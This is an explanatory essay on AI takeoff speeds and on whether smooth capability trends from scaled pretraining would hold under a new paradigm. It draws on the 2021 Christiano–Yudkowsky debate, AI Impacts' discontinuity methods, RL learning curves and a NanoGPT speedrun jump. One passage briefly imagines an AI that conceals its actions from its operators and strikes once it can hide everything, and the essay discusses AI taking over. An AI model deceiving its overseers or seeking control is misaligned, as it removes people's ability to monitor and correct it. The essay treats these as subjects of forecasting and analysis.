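# Whether the smooth progress of the language-model era would carry over to a new AI paradigm

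## What smooth progress, takeoff and a paradigm shift mean

Since 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, several measures of what AI systems can do have risen at a fairly regular pace. One is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Extending such a trend gives a forecast. But the models behind the trend were all built in much the same way, as large neural networks trained first on a huge body of text, and a laboratory might one day build a system differently, perhaps with a learning procedure closer to the brain's. Forecasters disagree over whether the trend is evidence about that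 system too. If it is, the new system should be somewhat better than the one before it, and people can prepare by extrapolating. Otherwise, the new system could have almost any level of capability.

### Pretraining, loss and reinforcement learning

Developers build current language models in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct pieces slightly more probable. Scaled pretraining means doing this with ever larger networks and ever more text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that scaled pretraining produces.

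Loss measures how badly the network predicts text it has not trained on. If the network gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, the loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and the model's loss is the average over many pieces. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, which is 2 and 10 in these two cases. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that give the loss as a function of compute, data and network size.

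In the second stage of training, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a checker or a human rater scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. A model can therefore get much better while its pretraining loss stays the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. So no one can check the claim that "AI progress has been smooth" unless it specifies a measure.

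### Jumps and changes of slope

Progress is smooth, or continuous, when it stays close to the earlier trend on the same measure. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance well above that trend. The research group AI Impacts surveyed past technologies for jumps and sizes each one by how many years of progress it delivers at once. The group explains this method in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability).

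Suppose a test score has risen 10 points a year, and a new system then adds 50 points, or five years of progress, in one step. If a year has passed since the last record, one of those five years was expected, so the jump is four years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a larger example, in which a measure that has been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts treats a jump of ten years as substantial and one of a hundred years as large. A measure that stalls for a century and then returns to its old trend line all at once does not count as a jump.

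The size of a jump depends a lot on the trend fitted to the earlier points. If yearly records of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are followed a year later by 64, the last step on an exponential trend is three doublings, or three years of progress. It took one year, so the jump is two years. On a straight line from 1 to 8, the same step is 24 years of progress, and the jump is 23 years. AI Impacts leans towards the exponential when the data are ambiguous, and leaves the choice to the researcher's judgement.

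The ten-year threshold also fits AI poorly, because it suits measures that improve slowly. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a leap from tasks that take a person a working week to tasks that take a working year, about fiftyfold, equals only some twenty months of progress at the trend rate. AI Impacts would not list that leap as substantial, though hardly anyone who lived through it would call it gradual. A low historical rate of ten-year jumps is therefore less reassuring about AI than it first appears.

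A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress. If the score that rose 10 points a year starts rising 25 points a year, no single step is dramatic, but after four years the score is 60 points above the old line, six years ahead of schedule. It takes a while to tell a change of slope from a one-time jump. AI Impacts usually starts a new trend only at the third point of a faster stretch, so it measures a single surprise against the old rate but treats two in a row as a new trend.

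OpenAI's own loss figures contain a bend of this kind. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's code. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The steep stretch covers less than a year, so it may not last. At that rate, somebody who measured only once a year would see seven years of progress at the old rate arrive between two measurements, and would record a jump where the denser series has a bend.

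### Continuous progress can still be fast

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest impact to AI far more capable than people. Arguments about takeoff often confuse whether it is continuous with whether it is fast. It is continuous if progress doesn't break from the earlier trend, and fast if a lot changes per month or year, so a continuous takeoff can be arbitrarily fast.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, it transforms society. A feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI would be similar. AI Impacts doesn't strictly count such a loop as a discontinuity, because each step is only a little quicker than the last, but concedes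 that it could feel much like one. In Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares to skiing down Mount Everest, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

The usual definition of a fast takeoff comes from "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without a complete four-year doubling before it, so that the world sees little of any intermediate stage. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of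 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

Perfectly smooth curves can fail the test. The online post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* and the replies to it use a simple model in which AI substitutes completely for human labour, so world output is the sum of human and AI output. In the table below, human output is 100 in year 0 and grows 3% a year, and the first year in which world output doubles runs from year 0 to year 1.

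| Year | AI output, tripling yearly | World output | AI output, quadrupling yearly | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 90 | 0.2 | 89 |
| −3 | 4 | 95 | 0.8 | 92 |
| −2 | 11 | 105 | 3 | 97 |
| −1 | 33 | 130 | 13 | 110 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 300 | 403 | 200 | 303 |

In a simple model that adds exponentially growing AI output to ordinary growth, the takeoff counts as slow if AI output triples each year, because world output more than doubles in the four years up to year 0. If AI output quadruples each year, the takeoff counts as fast, because world output grows only about 1.7-fold over the same four years before it doubles in one. In what is evidently his own reply to the post, Christiano raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but he puts nearly all of that on worlds close to the boundary and gives truly abrupt scenarios less than 10%.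 He also expects people and AI to remain useful to each other for some time, which would make the takeoff slower than in the simple model.

The test also has the weakness of measuring economic effect rather than ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-known critic of Christiano's view, expects world output to stay on its usual track until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption keep new technology from having much effect on it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate, he remarks that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gains little when design time is no longer what delays vaccines. If he is right, the test could indicate a "fast" takeoff even if AI abilities had grown steadily for years.

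There are few historical cases for calibrating what counts as a sudden takeoff. In a note for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for earlier periods in which world output doubled without having doubled over the preceding period four times as long. The three centuries after 1300 come close, but output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200 and then declined, so the later growth looks more like recovery from a slump than a sudden takeoff.

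The term "slow takeoff" is confusing. In a slow takeoff, as Christiano uses the term, AI changes the world earlier than in a fast one, because weaker systems already matter a great deal. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will predictably take the phrase to mean that powerful AI is far off, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

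### What counts as a new paradigm

A paradigm is a family of methods that share a training signal, a basic algorithm and a way of turning compute into ability. People use "paradigm shift" for changes in AI of very different sizes, and much of the dispute depends on which changes they mean.

The move from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the transformer changed the layout of the network and, with it, how much ability a given amount of compute could produce. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares all the words of a passage with one another at once, so it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. The way the models learn stayed the same, since language models of both types use gradient descent and learn by predicting the next word.

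Adding RL to a pretrained model goes further, because the training signal changes from prediction to reward. But the network is still a transformer trained by gradient descent, and it starts with what it learned in pretraining. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the best score on its index of capabilities has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Progress seems to have sped up when the method changed. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the two groups of models are not cleanly divided. Within the same few months, developers used more RL, used more compute on each answer and had models write out their reasoning, so it is hard to say which change caused the faster rise.

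A learning algorithm like the brain's would be a much bigger change, since it could replace the training signal, the algorithm and the relation between compute and ability at once. Nobody has built one that rivals the transformer, so nobody can quantify the change.

Ordinary improvements within an old paradigm can add up to a large gain, so the size of a gain alone doesn't show whether it belongs to a new paradigm. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's public data and with each year's public recipe for building and training them. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Because the models were small and the tests fairly easy, these figures may not hold for the largest models. Still, gains of that order came from improvements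 within pretraining.

The available evidence depends on what counts as a new paradigm. If RL on top of pretraining counts, one shift has already happened, and researchers can compare the trends before and after it. If it is an extension of the old paradigm, the language-model era contains no shift, and evidence has to come from earlier AI or other technologies.

### The 2021 conversations

Much of the argument took its present form in a series of online chats that MIRI hosted in late 2021. Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson on similar questions in 2008, and by 2021 Christiano had become the leading gradualist, meaning someone who expects smooth progress to continue up to and through the arrival of very powerful AI. The series began on 5 September, when Richard Ngo, a researcher who soon afterwards worked at OpenAI, questioned Yudkowsky about how hard alignment would be. MIRI's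 Nate Soares moderated. Ngo had also asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay "Takeoff Speeds", and on 14 September Yudkowsky went through it passage by passage in the chat. Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, joined in to argue with him live. Later rounds, which ran into November, brought in other participants listed in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2021), including Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

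According to the summary of the September debate in MIRI (2021), Christiano thinks the technology for AGI essentially exists already, in systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and needs steady scaling over the coming decades. Yudkowsky, according to the same summary, thinks nobody yet knows how to build AGI, and that the discovery will probably take people by surprise and lead very quickly to abilities that could save or destroy the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he allowed that gradient descent on giant stacks of transformers follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, but added that matters are different for MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games and Atari video games by RL. That remark contains an early form of the pretraining-specific view, that the recent smoothness comes from scaled pretraining and need not hold for another paradigm.

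## The case that smooth progress will carry over

Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" bases its case on what investors and engineers do when a technology is worth a great deal of money. It came out in February 2018, a year before OpenAI released GPT-2, so it does not depend on most of the curves that people now cite as evidence of smooth progress. The gradualist position is older than the essay. Astral Codex Ten traces it to Robin Hanson, who expected the first AIs to be uploads, meaning human brains copied into computers. Christiano kept Hanson's conclusion without the uploads, and told readers of the essay that Hanson's claims about intelligence being messy, with many parts, were irrelevant to the argument. So gradualists have already kept their view through one change in what they thought AI would look like.

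### A slightly worse system would already have paid

Suppose a company can raise a billion dollars to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano claims that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half a billion for a weaker system that could only transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits before the better one appeared. The same reasoning applies to a still weaker system some months before that, and so on back through a series of AIs, each a little worse than its successor but good enough to pay for itself. By the time the most powerful one arrives, its predecessors have already changed the world a great deal.

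The argument holds only if a slightly worse system is worth nearly as much as the better one and investors notice the opportunity. Christiano expects them to notice. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected spending to be more like trillions by the time AI could take over its own development.

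People who expect a sudden takeoff often suppose that AI lacks one crucial ingredient, and that adding it would turn a narrow system into a general thinker at once. Christiano replies that developers are trying to build useful systems, so if generality is that valuable, they will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it as early as they can. He expects the first general systems to be slow or clumsy, which means a single feature can improve abruptly while overall usefulness rises only modestly.

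This reasoning doesn't depend on transformers, text or gradient descent, so gradualists expect progress to stay smooth even if a new method replaces the current one. If a learning algorithm like the brain's were about to displace scaled pretraining, they would expect somebody to have sold a worse version already, or the first version to be only somewhat better than the best transformer on the market.

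### Many small gains, and one large one

Competition also affects the size of each advance. When few people have worked on a problem, one of them may find a change that doubles performance. After many engineers have searched for years, most of the remaining improvements are small, and many small gains add up to steadier progress than a few large ones. Christiano thought in 2021 that deep learning was approaching this point, because new ideas increasingly helped about as much as a modest increase in model size. He guessed that an LSTM with up-to-date fixes would lag only about threefold behind a transformer at modelling language.

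The NanoGPT speedrun is an example of such progress. It is a public contest to train a small network, originally the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In an April review, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Simple tuning, software upgrades and competent adaptations of known techniques accounted for a factor of about 21. One entrant, for example, gained 30% by switching to a newly released software library. Deeper ideas supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5.

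Much of the early progress was catching up, since most of the first 20 records brought in techniques that researchers elsewhere already used. Later records were smaller improvements. A list in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) shows that most records between 214 and 132 seconds saved less than 3%, and none saved as much as 8%. In July, METR (2026) chose the speedrun to test AI agents partly because its progress had been so regular. It estimated that each further 1% improvement took a skilled person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

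Three months later, Brunborg cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in one step by giving the network hints retrieved from stored n-grams, which are short runs of text.

| Date | Training time | Speedup since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| Start of 2025 | 214 seconds | 12.6-fold |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 2.5-fold |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's entry | 39.9 seconds | 2.1-fold |
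| October 2026, with Brunborg's entry | 6.7 seconds | 6.0-fold |

That step equals nearly two years of progress at the pace of the preceding 22 months. This is far less than the ten years that AI Impacts treats as substantial, but it is more than all the other gains since the start of 2025 combined. Dozens of people in the contest had been looking for this kind of gain.

A gradualist can answer that the speedrun never attracted much effort. At METR's rate, a sixfold speedup bought in steps of 1% would cost around $450,000 in labour, which is tiny beside the budget of a large laboratory, and Christiano has always expected jumps in areas that receive little money. That is a fair reply, but if the speedrun is too small for its jump to count against gradualism, its two years of small steps do not count for much in favour of it either.

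The contest also provides little evidence about larger models. METR warns that tricks found on a small network may fail on a large one, and cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefit grows with scale, including the transformer. Christiano's threefold gap between the LSTM and the transformer could therefore be much wider for bigger models.

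Over a longer period, the cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, according to a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). Many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. But two end points give only an average rate, and the cost could have fallen in a few big drops.

### Innovation and industry

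In September 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano differed over whether AGI would resemble an innovation or a performance measure for a large industry as a whole. Christiano agreed that this was where they differed. An innovation here means a new device from a small group, such as the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane. An industry forms once many firms are spending heavily to improve the device, as later happened with aircraft and semiconductors.

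Christiano argues that innovations rarely matter much when they are new. The Wright Flyer was a sudden advance, since earlier machines had not flown, but it came when the stakes were low. Aeroplanes had to get much better before they were important, and an industry grew up while they did. Cotra made the same argument about AI, saying that researchers discover the major ideas while the systems are still weak, and a long period of scaling and routine adjustment follows.

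On this account, AI has already had its Wright Flyer moment. Christiano's main example of an early prototype was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin and changed many researchers' minds about the method. By 2021, he said, deep learning looked like a typical industry that was scaling up more and more predictably. He expected AI to develop as computers, cars, solar panels and genome sequencing had.

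He considered nuclear weapons a partial exception, at the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI. Even they took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that he estimated made up about 35% of the world's munitions spending. A comparable surprise in AI would have to come from a project that outspent, or had better ideas than, an industry with trillions of dollars of research behind it.

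This leaves open how the pace of progress would change with a new paradigm. Its first version might be poor, as the gradualist expects and as the Wright Flyer was, but the laboratory that built it would already have the data centres, engineers and customers of a mature industry. It could therefore scale up in months, where aviation took decades. Even if the history of aircraft is a good guide to how well new methods work at first, it is a weaker guide to how quickly they improve.

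### Most of the ideas, little of the impact

Yudkowsky mainly objects to the inference that a product nearly as good as another will be nearly as valuable. He thinks small differences in design often separate a product that changes the world from one that nobody remembers. He asked where anyone could find a forerunner of Amazon that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much today, or a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, used 95% of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions.

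Both of his examples come from markets where the winner takes most of the business. A shop with nearly all of Amazon's ideas may be worth little because Amazon exists, even while total online sales grow steadily. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, saying that whole industries do sometimes earn money before they reach their most important product. His objection is weaker against the claim that progress across AI will be smooth than against the hope people may draw from it, that no firm will get far ahead. An industry's total output can grow smoothly even if one firm does.

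One objection to smooth progress comes from biology and does not depend on markets. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution did not select for the ability to build things. It selects for reproductive success, which changes gradually, while other traits can shift quickly as a by-product. Engineers select for usefulness directly, so usefulness should change gradually.

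Yudkowsky finds this too convenient. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small number of genes turned an ape into something that could master nuclear physics, so some small changes to a mind do bring a very wide range of abilities. Those changes remain possible when developers optimize for something else. A participant in the online discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that such changes probably existed but asks whether people building AI would fail to find them. Developers who keep trying every simple and powerful change should find each one early, while the rest of the system is still weak. The chimpanzee example then counts against gradualism only if developers can overlook something simple for a long time.

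A further difficulty is that thresholds in the world outside the AI can turn a small gain in ability into a complete change in behaviour. Yudkowsky imagines a system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It knows they would catch it, so it does nothing suspicious. A slightly better system that can hide everything acts at once. This is a good reason to doubt that effects on the world will be gradual, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in measured ability.

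### Money can go to the wrong place

The investment argument assumes that somebody will fund the weaker version, which Yudkowsky doubts will happen so reliably. A slightly worse AI may exist without producing the results that persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. During the 2021 debate he pointed to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks before markets fell sharply over them. He asked why investment in AI should be early and smooth if professional traders with fortunes at stake react late. Christiano noted, without drawing a conclusion, that the market had fallen 1.5% since the Friday before, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks.

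Christiano conceded that jumps occur where few people are working. Go, for example, had attracted very little investment before DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero advanced so fast. He thought Yudkowsky therefore had to assume that hardly anyone would be working towards AI powerful enough to dominate the world. The chance that one of many people working on it might have a cleverer idea was not enough. Christiano thought it unlikely that so few people would be working on it once the prize was obvious and the sums involved were enormous.

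Neglect is less far-fetched for a new paradigm, though, than for AI as a whole. The field spends hundreds of billions of dollars on transformers but explores the alternatives less thoroughly. A brain-like learning algorithm that performs worse than a language model at every paid task brings in no revenue, so its "slightly worse version" may go unnoticed in a small laboratory for years. The gradualist case therefore depends on the field funding enough unprofitable research to notice it. Some of this research does get funded, since a company that expects an enormous payoff has reason to back several approaches, but that is a weaker incentive than customers paying for a product that already works.

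Christiano himself described one way the argument would fail. If people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and that later changes, he thinks an abrupt takeoff is very likely. The improvements that would have come one after another would then all be available at once.

### Self-improvement and the chain reaction

"Takeoff Speeds" also covers AI that improves AI. Christiano argues that there will be AI that is mediocre at self-improvement before there is AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops do not work that way, and gives the example of a nuclear pile, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. If each neutron leads to an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation, a single neutron leads to an average of *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. A small difference in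 *k* can therefore determine whether the reaction dies down or runs away. After 10,000 generations, the average is about 0.00005 neutrons if *k* is 0.999 and about 22,000 if *k* is 1.001.

Yudkowsky accepts that a nuclear pile just short of critical came before the first critical one, but he puts it only an hour earlier. Continuity in the design guarantees a predecessor, but that predecessor could come years or minutes earlier.

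Christiano answers that human researchers are already making progress without AI, and that AI takes over the work when it becomes about as fast as they are. He expects it to make the whole field somewhat faster at first, then twice as fast, and only later much faster. He sees no reason for it to contribute almost nothing until it can double its own abilities in ten seconds.

This reply is consistent with the arithmetic of the pile. Human researchers are like an outside source that keeps adding neutrons. If each human advance enables AI to make *k* further advances, and each of those enables *k* more, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, which comes to 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. Research therefore moves twice as fast as it would with humans alone when *k* is 0.5, ten times as fast at 0.9, and a thousand times as fast at 0.999. Anyone measuring the speed of research would see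 *k* approaching 1 well in advance, unless it rose from 0.5 to 1 within days. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about that possibility. Both accept that an AI able to reach overwhelming power in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano thinks the gap would be years, while Yudkowsky sees no guarantee that it would be so long.

Even in Christiano's version, progress eventually becomes very fast. In his sketch, AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then in six months, then in three, and so on. If the times keep halving, ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, fit into just under twelve months. In Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten reports, significantly superhuman AI also follows within a year of AI that can do every human job.

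By mid-2026 AI was already speeding up its own development, though nobody could say precisely by how much. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview and about twofold from one of METR's own studies, and both come with caveats. These figures reflect how productive people feel, which can differ a lot from how fast the field moves.

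METR's own test gave more modest results. Starting from the speedrun's March record, its AI agents were more cost-effective than people only for budgets below about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, but the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. The test probably understates the present effect, because stronger models have appeared since and it left out people working with AI. AI that helps somewhat with research has come before AI that does it alone, as Christiano predicted. The most important part of his prediction is how long this stage lasts, and the evidence on that is still coming in.

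### How confident the gradualists were

Christiano never treated smooth progress as certain. He gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%, before the simple growth model described earlier raised his estimate. He was much surer that takeoff would not be extremely fast. When Cotra asked him in 2021 about a takeoff lasting two hours, he answered that he was basically at "no way".

He also held that the disagreement could be tested long before any takeoff. In an online exchange in 2023, he argued that a fast takeoff requires general AI to have had limited economic impact beforehand, somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. If someone spreads their expectations evenly over the six factors of ten in that range, annual revenue of $1 billion, roughly his estimate for the time, already rules out a third of them. By then, the growth of language models had doubled his own estimate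 of the chance that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world, from 25% to 50%.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects AGI to differ importantly from language models, rejected the test. He did not count language models as an early form of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff gave him no basis for predicting how much they would earn. Christiano replied that if language models transform the world first, the takeoff is slow whatever comes afterwards. Anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff must therefore expect language models to stop short of transforming the world, and should be able to say roughly where they will stop.

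## The case that smoothness belongs to scaled pretraining

In 2021 Yudkowsky allowed that giant stacks of transformers might improve fairly gradually, but added that "matters are different" for MuZero. He did not explain why, and elsewhere in Yudkowsky and Christiano he treats GPT-3 and MuZero alike, as systems whose abilities are broad but shallow. Defending that distinction requires identifying a feature of scaled pretraining that makes progress steady and that another method would lack, and there are several candidates.

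### Why predicting text might improve steadily

Pretraining rewards partial progress. The network makes about a thousand predictions on a thousand-word passage, and the loss scores each one on a continuous scale. If the network raises the probability of the right word from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, it will still almost never produce that word, but the loss on it falls by 2.3. At every stage of training, gradient descent can find something for the network to do slightly better.

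The loss also averages over many skills, from spelling to French verbs to arithmetic. Suppose it covered 1,000 skills of equal weight, and the network learned each one overnight, at a random time within ten years. It would learn about 100 skills each year, usually give or take ten, so the average would improve steadily even though each skill was learned suddenly. With only ten skills, the network would learn nothing in about a third of the years.

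This smoothing works only if the skills arrive independently. If they all depend on one underlying ability, they arrive together and the average jumps. Yudkowsky expects this to happen when an AI finds what he calls the core of generality. He remarked that even the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 could look as if a lot of things had clicked at once.

Steady growth in compute is another reason the yearly trend has been smooth. Companies raised money, ordered chips and built data centres for training runs whose size they fixed beforehand. A scaling law relates loss to compute, not to time, so if a laboratory in 2019 had multiplied its compute ten-thousandfold overnight, the law could have held perfectly while the yearly trend broke. Developers of a new method may not have to wait for new data centres, because they can start on hardware that companies already own. Yudkowsky imagines developers who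 get a human-like AI to work and then make it a hundred times larger simply by using a hundred times as many chips.

### Learning from reward

An RL agent may have to complete a whole task before it receives any reward. The table uses the example of a 20-step task that gives a reward only if every step is right. It compares the agent's chance of getting the reward with the loss it would have if each step were a word to predict.

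| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 in 8 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4 in 5 |

An agent that gets each step right 50% of the time gets rewards so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. At 80%, rewards come often enough for it to improve, which brings more rewards. Someone tracking only finished tasks would see a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, even if the agent's skill at single steps had risen evenly.

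EfficientZero, a late-2021 successor to MuZero, suggests how much a training signal that carries little information can slow learning. MuZero learns a model of the game so that it can look ahead, but it trains that model mainly on rewards and other single numbers. EfficientZero also trains its model to predict the network's own representation of the next screen, which consists of at least a few hundred numbers. With this and some other changes to the method, it scored nearly three times the previous best after about two hours of play per Atari game.

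Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what this meant. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view in the part of AI closest to AGI. He also complained that a ratio of scores reveals little, and asked how much more play the older system would have needed to catch up. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated about four times as much. Christiano suspected the true figure was higher, but he did not find a fourfold gain astonishing, since he guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of fourfold and twofold on the same benchmark. Few people had worked on the benchmark, and he thought just combining two existing methods would have beaten the record.

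In the same exchange, Shah observed that learning curves on Atari are much less stable than those of the GPT models, and often level off as training continues. This is better evidence for the pretraining-specific view than EfficientZero's score, because it describes how RL training ordinarily behaves, whereas Yudkowsky picked the score because it was striking. But EfficientZero improved on MuZero by adding a training signal like the one in pretraining, the prediction of what comes next. If researchers keep adding richer signals to RL methods, progress in RL may become steadier too.

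MuZero also differs from a language model in that it generates its own experience. In board games it played against itself, used its network to search several moves ahead, and trained the network to match the results of the search. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Text pretraining has no such loop, because people wrote the text and it does not improve as the network does.

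Yudkowsky points out that early humans could not have played superhuman Go after hearing the rules and practising for a day, but developers could give a young AGI that sort of ability. A system that could practise this way in many fields might pass the human level in all of them at about the same time. But this kind of practice needs an easy and reliable way to score attempts. Board games and some parts of mathematics and programming have one, but most jobs do not.

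This applies best to an agent that starts untrained and learns a few tasks. When developers add RL to a language model, they start with a network that already gets most steps right and train it on a wide range of tasks, which restores the averaging. Smooth scaling curves for this kind of RL would therefore count against the pretraining-specific view without refuting it. Its bolder prediction is about a learner that replaces pretraining altogether, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

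### New systems on steeper curves

Soares thinks people often misunderstand the kind of jump he has in mind, which is from one system to a redesigned one with a steeper learning curve. His example in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built by taking apart AlphaGo's design and reworking it. He says nobody claims that AlphaZero made sudden leaps during its own training, but it learned along a much steeper curve than AlphaGo. For Soares, the main disagreement is whether early AGI will improve because existing systems move further along their curves or because new systems start on steeper ones. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she too is usually thinking of one system doing much better than the one before it, so the two sides can agree on what to measure. If Soares is right about where the improvement will come from, a long series of pretrained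 models mainly shows how fast developers can move along one curve.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo argues that the size of the jump from one curve to another may depend on when somebody finds the new one. If compute and insight can substitute for each other, growing compute smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea produces a bigger jump if it arrives late, when compute is plentiful. His best guess is that AI researchers once used domain knowledge to make up for scarce compute, and now mostly look for ideas that make good use of abundant compute.

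Discovering an idea later produces a bigger jump, measured in years of progress, only if the idea's advantage grows with scale. Suppose the old method's performance rises as C^0.5, where C is compute, and the new method's rises as C^0.6. The new method is then better by a factor of C^0.1, so discovering it at a thousand units of compute doubles performance, while discovering it at a billion multiplies it by eight. An idea that doubles performance at every scale gives the same jump on an exponential trend whenever it arrives. Gundlach and colleagues classify the transformer as an idea whose benefit grows with scale, so the assumption is realistic for at least one important case.

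A late discovery also requires investors to have missed the idea until then. Yudkowsky calls such ideas secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could find out but few yet know. He reads Christiano as claiming that nobody can spend $1 billion on the path to AGI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the world should work that way, because a trillion dollars of AI research might all go to neighbouring ideas. Military research in general was likewise far larger than the project that built the first atomic pile.

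Benchmarks might not reveal the new method either. Christiano asked whether graphs of loss would look distinctive once AI reached the core of generality. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive technology could begin without a big jump on existing tasks and improve much faster on tasks that few people were yet testing. A new paradigm could plausibly begin this way, but if so, smooth benchmark results can hardly ever count as evidence against his view.

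### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main example of a jump in general intelligence is still the small genetic change that set humans apart from other apes. Abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were enough to build a nuclear plant, which takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other fields that our ancestors never practised.

This fits the pretraining-specific view well. On his account, gradient descent produces competence in many fields by memorising shallow patterns from enormous datasets. This can achieve a lot without whatever made humans general. If so, we couldn't use the smooth progress of pretraining to predict what happens when somebody finds that missing ingredient.

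In a passage Ngo quotes, Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. He argues that a chimpanzee's life depends very little on science or technology, so simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at them could go unused for a long time. A skill that hardly mattered can quickly become valuable as a species and its surroundings change, but natural selection cannot favor it in advance. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, although the group gains a great deal.

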